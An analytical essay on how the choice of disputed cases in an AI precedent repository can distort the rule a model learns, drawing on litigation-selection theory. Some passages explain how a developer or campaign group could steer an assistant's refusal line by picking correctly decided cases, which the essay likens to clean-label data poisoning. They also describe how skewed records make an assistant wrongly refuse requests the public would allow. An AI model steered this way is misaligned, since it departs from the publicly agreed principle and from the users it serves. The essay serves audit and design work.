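# How the Selection of Disputed Cases Shapes an AI Precedent Repository

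## What an AI precedent repository is and how a case gets into it

An AI precedent repository is a collection of decided cases that shows an AI system how a written principle applies in particular situations. The principle is a general rule for the system's behaviour, for example that an assistant should help unless a request carries a serious risk of harm to other people. Each entry describes one situation, such as a user's request, and the decision a group of people reached on it. An entry becomes a precedent when it guides later decisions. Where a public process has adopted the principle, the precedents are supposed to carry out what the public agreed to.

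Very few disagreements about a principle end up in an AI precedent repository. Someone has to complain, the complaint has to reach a body that decides it, and someone has to record the decision. If the recorded disputes differ from the rest, the AI system works from an unrepresentative sample. It may then apply the principle differently than the public would, even though the principle's wording has not changed and every recorded decision is correct.

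### Why a written principle leaves cases open

AI developers already steer their models with long written documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The wording of these documents often has several reasonable readings. As He, Nadeem and colleagues point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model told to minimise harm can count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational damage as well. Principles also conflict, as when being as helpful as possible would break a safety rule. And drafters cannot foresee everything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which still needs explicit rulings for messy or unforeseen cases.

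He and colleagues tested how much room for interpretation the wording leaves. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's constitution as plain rules and asked five language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of them. One dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement, and the models stood in for human readers, so the test is better evidence that the wording leaves room for interpretation than of how much it leaves.

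Some of the disagreement is noise. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave different models the same principles and asked which of two responses each principle favoured. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same response about 72 per cent of the time. But a single model agreed with its own earlier answers only about 80 per cent of the time.

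A capable model may be able to fill the gaps on its own. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution, told an audience at Yale Law School that the document mostly asks Claude to weigh considerations and use judgment. He thinks strict rules lose much of the detail of ordinary moral sense, which the models already grasp well. OpenAI argues, however, that intelligence does not settle which trade-off to make when people's values differ. This argument is especially strong for a principle that the public adopted, because the open question is what the public would decide, and a model's guess about that, however good, needs checking against actual decisions.

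### How recorded cases fill the gap

Law has long used cases for this purpose. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes a judge who starts from the rule, looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the new facts. The meaning of the rule becomes clearer as courts apply it to a diverse set of cases, and Caputo's account depends heavily on that diversity.

A repository can guide an AI system at the moment of decision. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, set out a procedure that either a person or a language model can follow:

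1. Software retrieves past cases whose descriptions resemble the new one. It measures resemblance as the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. The person or model marks each retrieved case as a precedent, or as inapplicable because some critical fact differs.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on five groups, and it beat written guidelines in four of them. It depends on what the repository contains, because a search returns the most similar cases even when none is very similar.

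Developers can also train a model on cases that show correct and incorrect behaviour, as *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) proposes, so that the model can handle new situations without looking anything up. Retrieval gives an auditor a list of the precedents behind each decision, whereas the influence of one training case is hard to trace afterwards.

### The University of Washington design

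The first detailed design for a repository came from the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the design on requests for legal advice.

The team began with 33 "seed" cases, each a question that someone might put to an AI system. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, and others from case studies and case law that a practising attorney on the team knew. In one example on the University of Washington project page, the user has let a man stay in an apartment as a favour. The guest will not leave, and has hit the user in an argument over money.

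In August 2023 the team brought together 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain, in six online workshops. The experts looked at the seed cases alongside five styles of answer: a content warning, a refusal that sends the user to a professional, general advice, specific advice with legal facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which styles were appropriate and which facts the choice depended on. In a poster on the project, Feng and colleagues count 28 of these facts, which they call dimensions, including where the users are and whether they include minors.

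The researchers then gave GPT-4, a language model, a seed case, one dimension to vary and the number of versions they wanted. In one seed case, a mobile-game company sells its users' data, and the dimension was the data practices of the firms that place advertisements in the games. GPT-4 wrote one version in which those firms collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they collect it and share it with the company. Such sets are useful because the cases differ mainly in a single fact, so if the right answer changes, that fact is probably the reason.

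In the last step, crowd workers from the public see a case with five answers, one in each style. They rate each answer on five-point scales for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also correct the details of the case. A case and its judgments make a complete entry, though the team had not decided how many judgments are enough.

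Feng and colleagues doubted that every case deserves a place. Cases may not make strong precedents if they lack key details or if people take no firm stance on them, for example because they care little about the outcome. This is sensible, since indifferent judgments teach a model very little. But the doubt is easily and wrongly extended to hard cases, meaning disputes on which informed people applying the same principle are closely divided. Half of them may firmly want the assistant to answer while the other half firmly wants it to refuse. A repository that dropped such cases along with the vague ones would contain little evidence of where the principle stops applying.

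The seed cases were already a selection, because people who post on r/legaladvice know the forum and have a problem that seems worth writing up. GPT-4's variations stay close to the problems they posted. Feng and colleagues planned to keep adding new queries that have no close precedent in the repository. Its contents would then depend on which queries it receives rather than on which cases researchers assemble.

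### What has followed, and what is in use

By August 2026 the team had posted no results from the crowd pilot on its University of Washington project page. Several members had meanwhile moved on to systems in which cases help people write better rules. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) first observed nine mental-health experts in 19 workshops that OpenAI organised in early 2024, where the experts sorted example queries and drafted rules for a model's behaviour. They then built an editor in which small groups draft such rules together and try them on scenarios. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) generates cases meant to provoke discussion about how a community's chatbot should behave, and ran for five days on six servers of the chat platform Discord. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), members of a community vote on concrete cases and revise their written policy in response.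 All three systems produce revised text, and later decisions do not have to follow the cases.

The AI & Democracy Foundation, an American non-profit, has continued to pursue the idea of precedent in a project called "Case Law for AI". The foundation's team includes Quan Ze Chen, a co-author of the Washington design. As of June 2026, the foundation still described the project as "exploring" how case-law approaches could connect public deliberation to AI systems.

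No AI developer has announced that it regularly uses a repository of publicly decided cases. The nearest thing in regular use is the set of examples in OpenAI's Model Spec. Each is a short prompt, usually with one response that complies and one that does not. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant supplies it in the compliant response, but first demands an ethical justification in the other. OpenAI keeps the examples few and often picks hard prompts near an important decision boundary. It chooses both the cases and the answers, so the examples do not come from disputes and the public has no part in deciding them. The idea is at an earlier stage at Anthropic, whose constitution leaves room for publishing examples of hard cases. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) talked about a possible body of "case law" when they discussed the constitution for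 the legal publication Lawfare. Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character.

### The four stages at which disputes drop out

A working repository would draw on the dispute population, which is all the situations in which people could disagree about what the principle requires, whether or not anyone records them. Between that population and the store, a dispute can drop out at four stages:

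1. Nobody raises it. A user who meets a needless refusal rewords the request or gives up.
2. The parties resolve it without a ruling. The developer might, for example, restore the complainant's access, and the complaint ends there.
3. The deciding body declines it. That body could be a company team, a citizens' panel or something like the proposed AI Court, and the disputes it agrees to decide make up its docket.
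4. Nobody records the ruling as a precedent. The body settles the matter for the people involved, and the repository stays as it was.

A little notation makes the consequence exact. For a dispute of type x, let r(x) be the chance that someone raises it and u(x) the chance that, once raised, it stays unresolved long enough to reach the deciding body. Let a(x) be the chance that the body accepts and decides it, and w(x) the chance that the ruling then enters the repository. The chance that the dispute becomes a precedent is

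s(x) = r(x) × u(x) × a(x) × w(x).

If each of the four chances were one in ten, 10,000 disputes would leave a single precedent. The record would be tiny, but it would not tend to favour any type of dispute if the chances were the same for all types. When s(x) varies with x, types with a high chance of survival tend to make up a larger share of the record than of the dispute population. This is because the expected share of type x in the record is proportional to f(x) × s(x), where f(x) is its share of the population. Such a difference, caused by the way cases get recorded, is called a selection effect.

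### The public's reading and the effective meaning

To tell whether a selection effect matters, an auditor needs to compare the system's behaviour with the public's reading of a dispute, which is the decision that a representative, informed panel of the public would give under the principle. The effective meaning of the principle is the rule the system actually follows when it decides cases using both the principle and the repository. Since models differ in how they read the same text, a new model can change the effective meaning even if the repository stays the same. To isolate the repository's effect, an auditor therefore has to hold the model fixed.

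The public may be divided, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures by how much. The researchers wrote 20 policies on campus speech, paraphrased 20 real controversies, and asked American adults whether each policy permitted or prohibited the conduct in each case. Thirty people judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. If p is the share of judgments that a policy permits the conduct in a case, the disagreement score for that case is 4p(1 − p). The score is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 at a split of 90 to 10, 0.96 at 60 to 40, and 1 at an even split. A case also scores 1 if every rater is undecided, and Dong and colleagues separate this indecision from conflict between raters who have made up their minds. A policy's overall score is the average over the cases, so the same policy can look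 clear or ambiguous depending on which cases the researchers choose.

When the public is closely split, its reading is still the majority's decision, but a panel drawn from the public can easily reach the opposite one. If 52 per cent of the public would allow a request, a random panel of 101 people will vote to refuse it about one time in three. A repository should therefore store the split along with the decision. The Washington team's answer to division is that people who lose a decision may still accept it as valid if the process represented their views. Such a process can make a close ruling legitimate, but the ruling remains an imprecise guide to what the public thinks.

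A simplified example uses the principle that an assistant should help unless a request carries a serious risk of harm to other people, and treats every request as a possible dispute. Each request has a risk score from 0 to 100, and requests are spread evenly along the scale, so each one-point step holds one per cent of them. The public would allow requests below 60 and refuse the rest, so the decision line, the point at which the correct answer changes from allow to refuse, is at 60. Opinion is closely divided near 60, and hardly anyone disagrees about a request at 5 or 95. Real requests have no scores, and real risks do not fit on one scale, but the simplification makes errors easy to count. If the assistant refuses everything from 50 upwards, it wrongly refuses ten of every hundred requests, all of which the public would allow.

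Suppose that a dispute with a score between 50 and 70 has one chance in 100 of becoming a precedent, and any other dispute has one chance in 1,000. Out of 100,000 disputes, the 20,000 in that range would yield about 200 precedents and the other 80,000 about 80. A fifth of the disputes would supply roughly 70 per cent of the record, even if all 280 decisions agreed with the public's reading.

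## How correctly decided cases can teach the wrong rule

Whether a record that over-represents some disputes is misleading depends on how the AI system uses the recorded cases to decide new ones. The simplest method, which computer scientists call the nearest-neighbour rule, is to treat each new case like the nearest recorded one. On the risk scale of the running example, this rule puts the cutoff for refusal halfway between the riskiest allowed request on record and the least risky refused one.

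A nearest-neighbour reader would do well with the 280 precedents described above. About 200 of them have scores between 50 and 70, so the gap between the closest allowed and refused cases is usually a fraction of a point, and the reader would draw the line almost exactly at 60. It would do worse if few precedents had scores near the line.

### Two correct precedents and a misplaced line

Suppose a repository has only two cases, an allowed request at 20 and a refused one at 62. Both decisions agree with the public's reading, which puts the line at 60. The assistant puts its line halfway between the two cases, at 41, and refuses everything from there upwards. It therefore refuses the requests from 41 to 59, which are 19 of every hundred and which the public would allow. The error arises because the allowed case is 40 points from the public's line and the refused case is only two points from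 it.

If the riskiest allowed case is at a and the least risky refused case is at r, the line falls at (a + r)/2. Adding an allowed case at 58 therefore moves the line to 60 and removes the error. The case at 20 stays in the repository but no longer affects where the line falls, because every request near the line is now closer to 58 or 62 than to 20.

Cases far from the correct line can also lead the assistant to the right line if they happen to be equally far from it on either side, but the result is fragile. An allowed case at 25 and a refused one at 95 put the assistant's line at 60, which is correct. If the deciding body then correctly allows a request at 55, the assistant's line moves to 75, and it wrongly allows 15 of every hundred requests. With an allowed case at 58 and a refused one at 62 on record, further correct decisions can never move the line more than one point from 60.

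Someone could use the same arithmetic to steer the assistant. An allowed case at 28 and a refused case at 62 put the line at 45, while an allowed case at 59 and a refused case at 91 put it at 75. By choosing two cases, both decided correctly, a person could place the line anywhere from 30 to just below 80. A developer that wants fewer refusals might have reason to do this, as might a campaign group that wants more.

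| Allowed cases | Refused cases | Line | Errors per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 41 | 19 wrongly refused |
| 20, 58 | 62 | 60 | None |
| 28 | 62 | 45 | 15 wrongly refused |
| 59 | 91 | 75 | 15 wrongly allowed |
| 25 | 95 | 60 | None |
| 25, 55 | 95 | 75 | 15 wrongly allowed |

An auditor who checked these records decision by decision would find nothing to correct. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has made a related argument that courts learn only from the biased sample of disputes that reach them.

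### A model of steering through the choice of cases

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of steering mathematically. Strategic litigation means bringing a case to court for its wider effects, such as the precedent it sets. A famous example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which litigators challenged segregated schools in order to attack the doctrine behind racial segregation in general.

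The model has three actors:

- A high court decides every case it receives by a fixed rule, f*.
- A lower court sees the high court's past decisions and derives its own rule, f, from them. It uses a fixed method, and f always agrees with every precedent.
- A litigator wants the lower court to follow a third rule, g. The litigator knows f* and the lower court's method, and chooses which cases to bring to the high court.

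The litigator wants f(x) to match g(x) as often as possible over the cases x that the litigator cares about. In an AI precedent repository, the high court corresponds to the deciding body, the lower court to the AI system, and the litigator to anyone who can influence which disputes get a ruling. If the deciding body always agrees with the public, f* is the public's reading.

The litigator can choose which cases the court rules on but cannot change the rulings. Dutz and colleagues compare this to clean-label data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by adding correctly labelled examples to its training data, so checking the labels does not protect against the attack.

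A litigator can gain by deliberately bringing a case they are certain to lose. Suppose that a litigator wants the assistant to refuse 95 per cent of requests and allow the other 5 per cent, while the high court would do the reverse. There are no precedents, and the lower court allows everything. The litigator brings a request from the 5 per cent and asks the high court to allow it. The high court refuses, and that refusal becomes the only precedent, so the lower court starts to refuse everything. It then agrees with the litigator on 95 per cent of requests instead of 5.

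A less extreme version occurs in the running example. A litigator wants the line at 75. The only precedent is an allowed case at 59, so the assistant allows everything, including the 25 of every hundred requests that the litigator wants it to refuse. The litigator argues for allowing the only available dispute, at 74, and loses. The new refusal puts the line at 66.5, so the assistant now departs from the litigator's wishes on only 8.5 of every hundred requests. How often a party wins is therefore a poor guide to whether the record is moving toward the line it wants.

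A litigator who picks cases one at a time, always choosing whichever helps most at the moment, can permanently put their own goal out of reach. Suppose a litigator wants the line at 52, and the assistant refuses everything when it has no precedents. Any single allowed case would make the assistant allow everything, which suits this litigator slightly better, so all allowed cases look equally good. But if the litigator picks one at 50, the line can never again fall below 55, because no case below 60 can be refused under the public's reading. With some planning, the litigator could have put the line exactly at 52 by choosing an allowed case at 42 and a refused case at 62.

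The same problem can arise for a person who only wants the assistant to follow the public. In another example from Dutz and colleagues, the litigator and the high court agree completely. The right rule allows the lowest third of the scale, refuses the middle third and allows the top third. The lower court begins by allowing everything. Adding one or two cases doesn't reduce the errors, because two cases can create only one boundary. Three cases, one in the middle of each third, reproduce the rule exactly, but a repository manager who accepted only additions that helped immediately would never reach it.

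Planning ahead takes little computing when cases lie on one scale. Dutz and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best set by working through a pool of cases from left to right. The number of steps grows with the square of the pool's size.

**Two correctly decided cases can be enough to teach the wrong rule.** Most disputes turn on several facts, so the second half of the analysis treats each case as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each fact. The high court's rule is a flat boundary through that space, which is a straight line when there are two facts. The lower court learns with a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side.

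Dutz and colleagues prove that if any set of cases can make the lower court adopt a given linear rule g, two cases can do it, provided that the litigator may bring any case imaginable. The conditions depend on the angle between the two rules:

- If g is tilted relative to f* by more than 0 but less than 90 degrees, the litigator can achieve it as long as no existing precedent lies where the two rules disagree, and none lies exactly on g's boundary.
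- If g is parallel to f* and faces the same way, existing precedents must not be too close to g. The minimum distance is the gap between the two boundaries.
- If the tilt is 90 degrees or more, no choice of cases works.

The parallel case matches the steering in the running example. To move the line from 60 to 45, the litigator needs a record with no cases between 30 and 60. One allowed case at 50 would keep the line at 55 or higher.

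A tilt in the learned boundary can do more damage. Suppose requests are scored from 0 to 100 on the severity of the possible harm and on how technical the wording is. The public would refuse a request when severity reaches 60, regardless of wording. A litigator brings two similar cases. The first has severity 59 and technicality 45, and the deciding body allows it. The second has severity 61 and technicality 55, and the body refuses it. Both rulings are right, and they differ because of severity. But the gap in technicality between the two cases is five times the gap in severity, so the learned boundary depends mostly on the wording. The assistant will allow a request with severity 95 and technicality 10, and refuse one with severity 5 and technicality 70. If requests were spread evenly over both scores, it would decide about 45% of them differently from the public.

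One well-placed precedent prevents this outcome. The lower court must respect a recorded refusal at severity 95 and technicality 10, which contradicts the litigator's rule. Easy cases can therefore show which facts matter, even though they do little to fix the position of a line on a single scale. Varying one fact at a time, as the University of Washington team does, also helps.

Real litigators cannot invent disputes, and when they must choose from a finite pool, at most d + 1 cases are enough to produce any linear rule the pool can produce, where d is the number of dimensions. For the 28 dimensions that the Washington team's legal experts named, that is 29 cases. Finding them is harder, because the simple search that Dutz and colleagues describe tries every combination of up to d + 1 cases. If the high court has changed its view and discards old precedents that no longer fit, a litigator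 who can bring any case may need up to 2d + 1 cases.

Dutz and colleagues call their model highly stylised and doubt that it reveals much about real American courts. Their litigator knows in advance how the court will rule. The court makes no random errors and gives no reasons, and no rival litigator brings cases that would disrupt the plan. The first assumption is more realistic for AI than for courts, since anyone with access to an assistant can try out cases and observe how it responds. The most important difference is that the lower court in their model has only the precedents to go on, while a language model also has the written principle and a great deal learned in training.

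### How far language models resemble these learners

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with a nearest-neighbour program on six text-classification tasks. For each text, they retrieved the most similar labelled examples and gave them to both the models and the program. When the examples were relevant, the models and the program usually gave the same answers. With ten examples on a news-sorting task, agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the program was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was close to zero on a task of recognising machine-written text, for which fewer of the retrieved examples were relevant.

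The program and the model agreed on news stories partly because both were usually right. On film reviews, the program classified 72 per cent correctly with ten examples and GPT-4o-mini 92 per cent, so the model was not just copying neighbouring examples. Narnoli and Surdeanu think that models fall back on their training when the examples are unhelpful. These models were small by current standards, and a stronger one may have more to fall back on.

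The design of a repository can also impose nearest-neighbour behaviour. Chen and Zhang's procedure gives a new case the most common decision among the cases that the reader marks as applicable, and breaks ties by following the closest case. For example, a request at 45 might arrive when the record contains only the allowed case at 20 and the refused case at 62. If the reader marks both as applicable, or neither, the assistant follows the closer case at 62 and wrongly refuses. It avoids this mistake only if the reader sees that the refusal at 62 should not apply, which takes some understanding of the principle.

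Chen and Zhang tested the procedure with 95 people and a version of GPT-4. The task was either to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, or to rate how toxic a social media post is on a five-point scale, as judged by two groups with different experience of online abuse. In the four groups where precedents helped significantly, people were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with written guidelines, and the model was 20.8 to 32.9 points more accurate. People who could look at the precedents but were free to decide otherwise showed no significant gain in those four groups.

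These are large gains, but they come from a favourable record. The precedents were a random tenth of the data, and Chen and Zhang chose Reddit communities without a strong lean towards keeping or removing comments. They varied how many cases the search returned, from one to 15, and whether the precedents were binding, but not which cases were in the record.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* tested three open models with either a long list of safety rules or a few short rules and illustrative cases. All three complied with harmful requests disguised by an automated attack less often when given the cases than when given the long rules. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 complied 72 per cent of the time with the cases and 78 per cent with the long rules, but only 44 per cent with neither, so both additions made this model more likely to comply. Because the two sets of instructions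 also differed in the length of their rules, it is hard to attribute the difference between them to the cases.

Training worked better. The researchers trained models on 500 harmful requests using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A model lost a point for complying, gained one for refusing and giving its reasoning, and got nothing for refusing without giving it. Under the same attack, the Llama model's compliance fell from 44 to 20 per cent.

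The model should have refused all 500 of those requests, so the experiment unintentionally tests the effect of a one-sided record. After training, the model still answered 89 per cent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 88 per cent before, perhaps because the training penalised large departures from the original model. But those requests were plainly safe and only sounded alarming, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company, so the result doesn't show whether training changed which hard cases the model refuses.

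### What happens when researchers change the cases

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of how the choice of precedents affects a model that also has written rules. Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the online games shop Steam, and wrote requests that might or might not qualify. They kept 65 on which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave different answers when asked repeatedly. They then paired each request with three precedents that differed from it only in a few details, which made all three clearly approvable or all three clearly not. They also removed or reversed the recorded decisions, to separate the influence of a precedent's decision from that of its facts.

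| Precedents shown with the request | Requests approved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.1% |
| Approvable cases, correctly recorded as approved | 44.1% |
| Deniable cases, correctly recorded as denied | 28.7% |
| Approvable cases, no decision shown | 33.1% |
| Deniable cases, no decision shown | 59.2% |
| Approvable cases, wrongly recorded as denied | 5.6% |
| Deniable cases, wrongly recorded as approved | 73.6% |

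DeepSeek approved 44 per cent of requests when shown correct approvals and 29 per cent when shown correct denials. The policy and the requests were the same in both conditions, and all the precedents were correct, so the choice of cases moved approvals by about 15 percentage points. A nearest-neighbour reader, which copies the decision in the most similar precedent, would have approved every request in the first condition and none in the second.

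The effect is smaller than the nearest-neighbour rule predicts because the precedents' decisions and their facts push approvals in opposite directions. Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised approvals by about 42 points on average. But when no decisions were shown, precedents with approvable facts led to 26 points fewer approvals than precedents with deniable facts. In one example, a customer wants a refund after three hours of play. Steam guarantees refunds only below two hours and reviews other requests individually. The approvable precedents all involve less than two hours, so the customer's request can look weak by comparison.

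A good judge might also reason this way if the comparison exposed a real defect in the request. To check whether it did, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests under the written policies. The precedents' facts lowered approvals about as much for requests the people would approve as for those they would deny, so at least some of the effect is a distortion.

When the precedents were about a different request under the same policy, the effect of their recorded decisions shrank to 9 points, while the effect of their facts was still 22 points in the opposite direction. If the two effects add up, as they nearly do for the close copies, correct approvals would make DeepSeek about 13 points less likely to approve than correct denials would. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on that figure, but they suggest that adding allowed cases to make an assistant more permissive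 could make it less permissive.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, showed both influences on the same requests. DeepSeek always denied some requests when it had no precedents, and for those, changing the decisions recorded in another request's precedents made practically no difference. The danger is therefore mostly in hard cases. The effects may be weaker in practice, because Yao and colleagues wrote the precedents themselves and always showed three of the same kind, whereas a search of a real repository would often return a mixture.

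*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied the balance of positive and negative examples given to a small Llama model that judges whether answers to questions about videos are acceptable. The model saw four worked examples, much as a rater might consult a repository when judging an assistant's responses. When one or two of the examples were acceptances, the model's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human reviewers' rate. When three were acceptances, its rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one set of videos and 19.5 points above it on another.

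An excess of rejections had almost no effect, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to the judge's existing tendency to accept. The evidence for this asymmetry is thin because they used only one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of questions. Other models may not lean towards acceptance, and one that safety training has made quick to refuse might react more strongly to an excess of refusals.

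*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models from 2024 by giving them medical images with their diagnoses as examples. The share of new images that the models called positive rose and fell with the share of positive examples, in a nearly straight line. The diagnoses for the skin images came from biopsies, so those examples were as reliable as such examples can be.

A model that picks up proportions in this way would be misled by a record that works well for a nearest-neighbour reader. In the running example, the public would refuse 40 per cent of all requests. The record of 280 precedents over-represents scores between 50 and 70, and about 130 of its precedents, or 46 per cent, are refusals. The additional hard cases locate the line very precisely, but they also make refusal look more common than it should be.

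Proportions within groups also matter. Xu and colleagues kept the number of examples constant but made cancer more common in examples from patients with one skin tone than in those from patients with another. The models' predictions for new patients from the two groups then differed by up to 30 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the groups were men and women, the largest difference was about 10 points, possibly because the models were worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray than skin tone from a photograph. A repository with equal numbers of allowed and refused cases could have the same problem if most of its cases about, say, teenagers were refusals.

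## Which disputes are fought to a decision and which are settled

Most lawsuits end without a ruling because the two sides agree on a payment, which saves the cost of a trial but sets no precedent. Economists and legal scholars have studied for four decades how disputes that go to trial differ from those that settle. Their answers are relevant to u(x), the chance that a dispute, once raised, reaches a deciding body before it is resolved.

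Much of this work starts from the model in Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), in which clear cases tend to settle and close ones tend to go to trial. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) explains why with the example of a traffic accident. The speed limit was 30 miles per hour, and the driver is liable if she exceeded it. Each side estimates her speed from memory, witnesses and physical evidence, and can be wrong by about 5 miles per hour. If she was driving at 50, she might estimate 45 and the injured person 55. Both estimates mean that she will lose, so the two sides can agree on a payment. If she was driving at 30, she might estimate 25 and the injured person 35. Each then expects to win, and negotiations are likely to fail.

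### The Priest-Klein model step by step

1. Every dispute has a position y on a line. The further to the right it lies, the stronger the facts are for the plaintiff, the person who sues.
2. The legal standard is a point y* on the same line, and both parties know where it is. The plaintiff wins at trial if y is at or above y*, and loses otherwise.
3. Neither party knows y exactly. The plaintiff's estimate is y plus an error, and the defendant's is y plus a separate error. Both errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
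4. Each party works out from its own estimate how likely the plaintiff is to win. The plaintiff's figure is P_p and the defendant's is P_d.
5. Each party compares a trial with a settlement. J is the amount of damages at stake, C_p and C_d are the two parties' costs of a trial, and S_p and S_d are their costs of settling. The plaintiff will accept no less than P_p × J − C_p + S_p. The defendant will pay no more than P_d × J + C_d − S_d.

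The parties go to trial when the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum. If C stands for the two trial costs added together and S for the two settlement costs, the condition becomes

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J.

The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is than the defendant about the plaintiff's chances of winning. The right side is what the parties would jointly save by settling, as a share of the damages.

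Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, compare two disputes in which the parties' estimates are equally far apart. In the first, the plaintiff's estimate lies exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's lies one standard deviation to the left. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 per cent and the defendant puts it at 16, a gap of 34 points. In the second, both estimates lie two standard deviations further left. The plaintiff then puts the chance at 2.2 per cent and the defendant at 0.1, a gap of only about 2 points.

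Suppose the damages are $100,000, and each party would pay $15,000 for a trial or $5,000 to settle. The threshold (C − S)/J is 20 percentage points. In the dispute at the standard, the plaintiff wants at least $40,000 and the defendant will pay at most $26,000, so they go to trial. In the dispute far from the standard, the plaintiff expects to lose at trial and the defendant would pay up to about $10,000 to avoid one, so they settle.

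Close disputes often settle too. A trial requires the plaintiff to be more optimistic about the plaintiff's case than the defendant is, and the parties' errors are just as likely to produce the opposite. In the model, with a threshold of 20 points, 32 per cent of disputes exactly at the standard go to trial. The figure drops to about 9 per cent at a distance of two standard deviations and about 1 per cent at three.

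Disputes are also more likely to go to trial when more money is at stake. If the costs stay the same, raising the damages to $400,000 lowers the threshold to 5 points and sends many more disputes to trial, while damages of only $20,000 put the threshold at 100 points and no dispute is tried. Leandra Lederman's study of United States Tax Court cases, which Klerman and Lee discuss, found more trials where the stakes were higher.

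The model's best-known prediction is that plaintiffs win about half of trials when the parties' estimates are accurate enough, even if plaintiffs would have won nearly all or hardly any of the disputes as a whole. As the estimates become more accurate, the disputes that go to trial come from a narrower band around the standard. A narrow enough band contains about as many disputes just to the right of the standard as just to the left. The prediction assumes that both parties have the same amount at stake.

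### Five hypotheses and how they have fared

Klerman and Lee separate five hypotheses in Priest and Klein's article, which supported them with graphs and simulations. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) gave the first rigorous proofs 32 years later.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Theory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes | True in nearly all models | Strong, with one notable exception |
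| Fifty-per-cent limit | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties predict outcomes more accurately | Proved for the original model and true in some later ones | Mixed |
| Fifty-per-cent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True only for some distributions of disputes and levels of accuracy | Hard to obtain, since settled disputes have no verdict |
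| Asymmetric stakes | The party with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | Proved for the original model as predictions become accurate | Weak |
| No inferences | Win rates reveal nothing about the legal standard or the people who decide | False under many plausible assumptions | Limited, but against it |

Some of the weak evidence on stakes comes from Kessler and colleagues, who compared many types of lawsuit and found that plaintiffs won 3.8 per cent less often where defendants had more to lose. The result was of borderline statistical significance.

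Many disputes do not settle. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, and in other countries it is often 20 per cent or lower. Where so many disputes fail to settle, the parties' predictions cannot be very accurate, and cases some way from the standard also reach a decision. Priest and Klein thought selection was so strong that nobody could learn about the law from win rates. Only about one American case in a hundred reached trial, and they concluded that the other 99 settled, but later research showed that judges dispose of many cases on motions, without a trial.

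Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, therefore argue that win rates can be informative. Under a wide range of assumptions, plaintiffs win more trials when the law becomes sufficiently more favourable to them, and Klerman and Lee expect the change to be visible in samples of reasonable size. Siegelman and Donohue had earlier found that win rates also respond to the quality of cases. They reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more reason to sue, even on weak claims of discrimination, because new work is hard to find. Consistent with this, plaintiffs won less often in recessions.

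Gelbach (2016) calls Klerman and Lee's position "unduly optimistic". He shows that the main models of litigation share a common mathematical form, so a win rate that seems to favour one model can usually be reconciled with the others. A repository's simplest statistic, the share of cases that complainants win, is similarly hard to interpret. If that share falls from one year to the next, the cause could be a better assistant, weaker complaints or a change in which complaints the developer settles.

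### What settled cases reveal

The most direct test of selection is to compare settled disputes with tried ones, but this is rarely possible because settlements leave few public records. Insurance companies, however, keep files on both. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judge whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury. Of the claims the doctors attributed to error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

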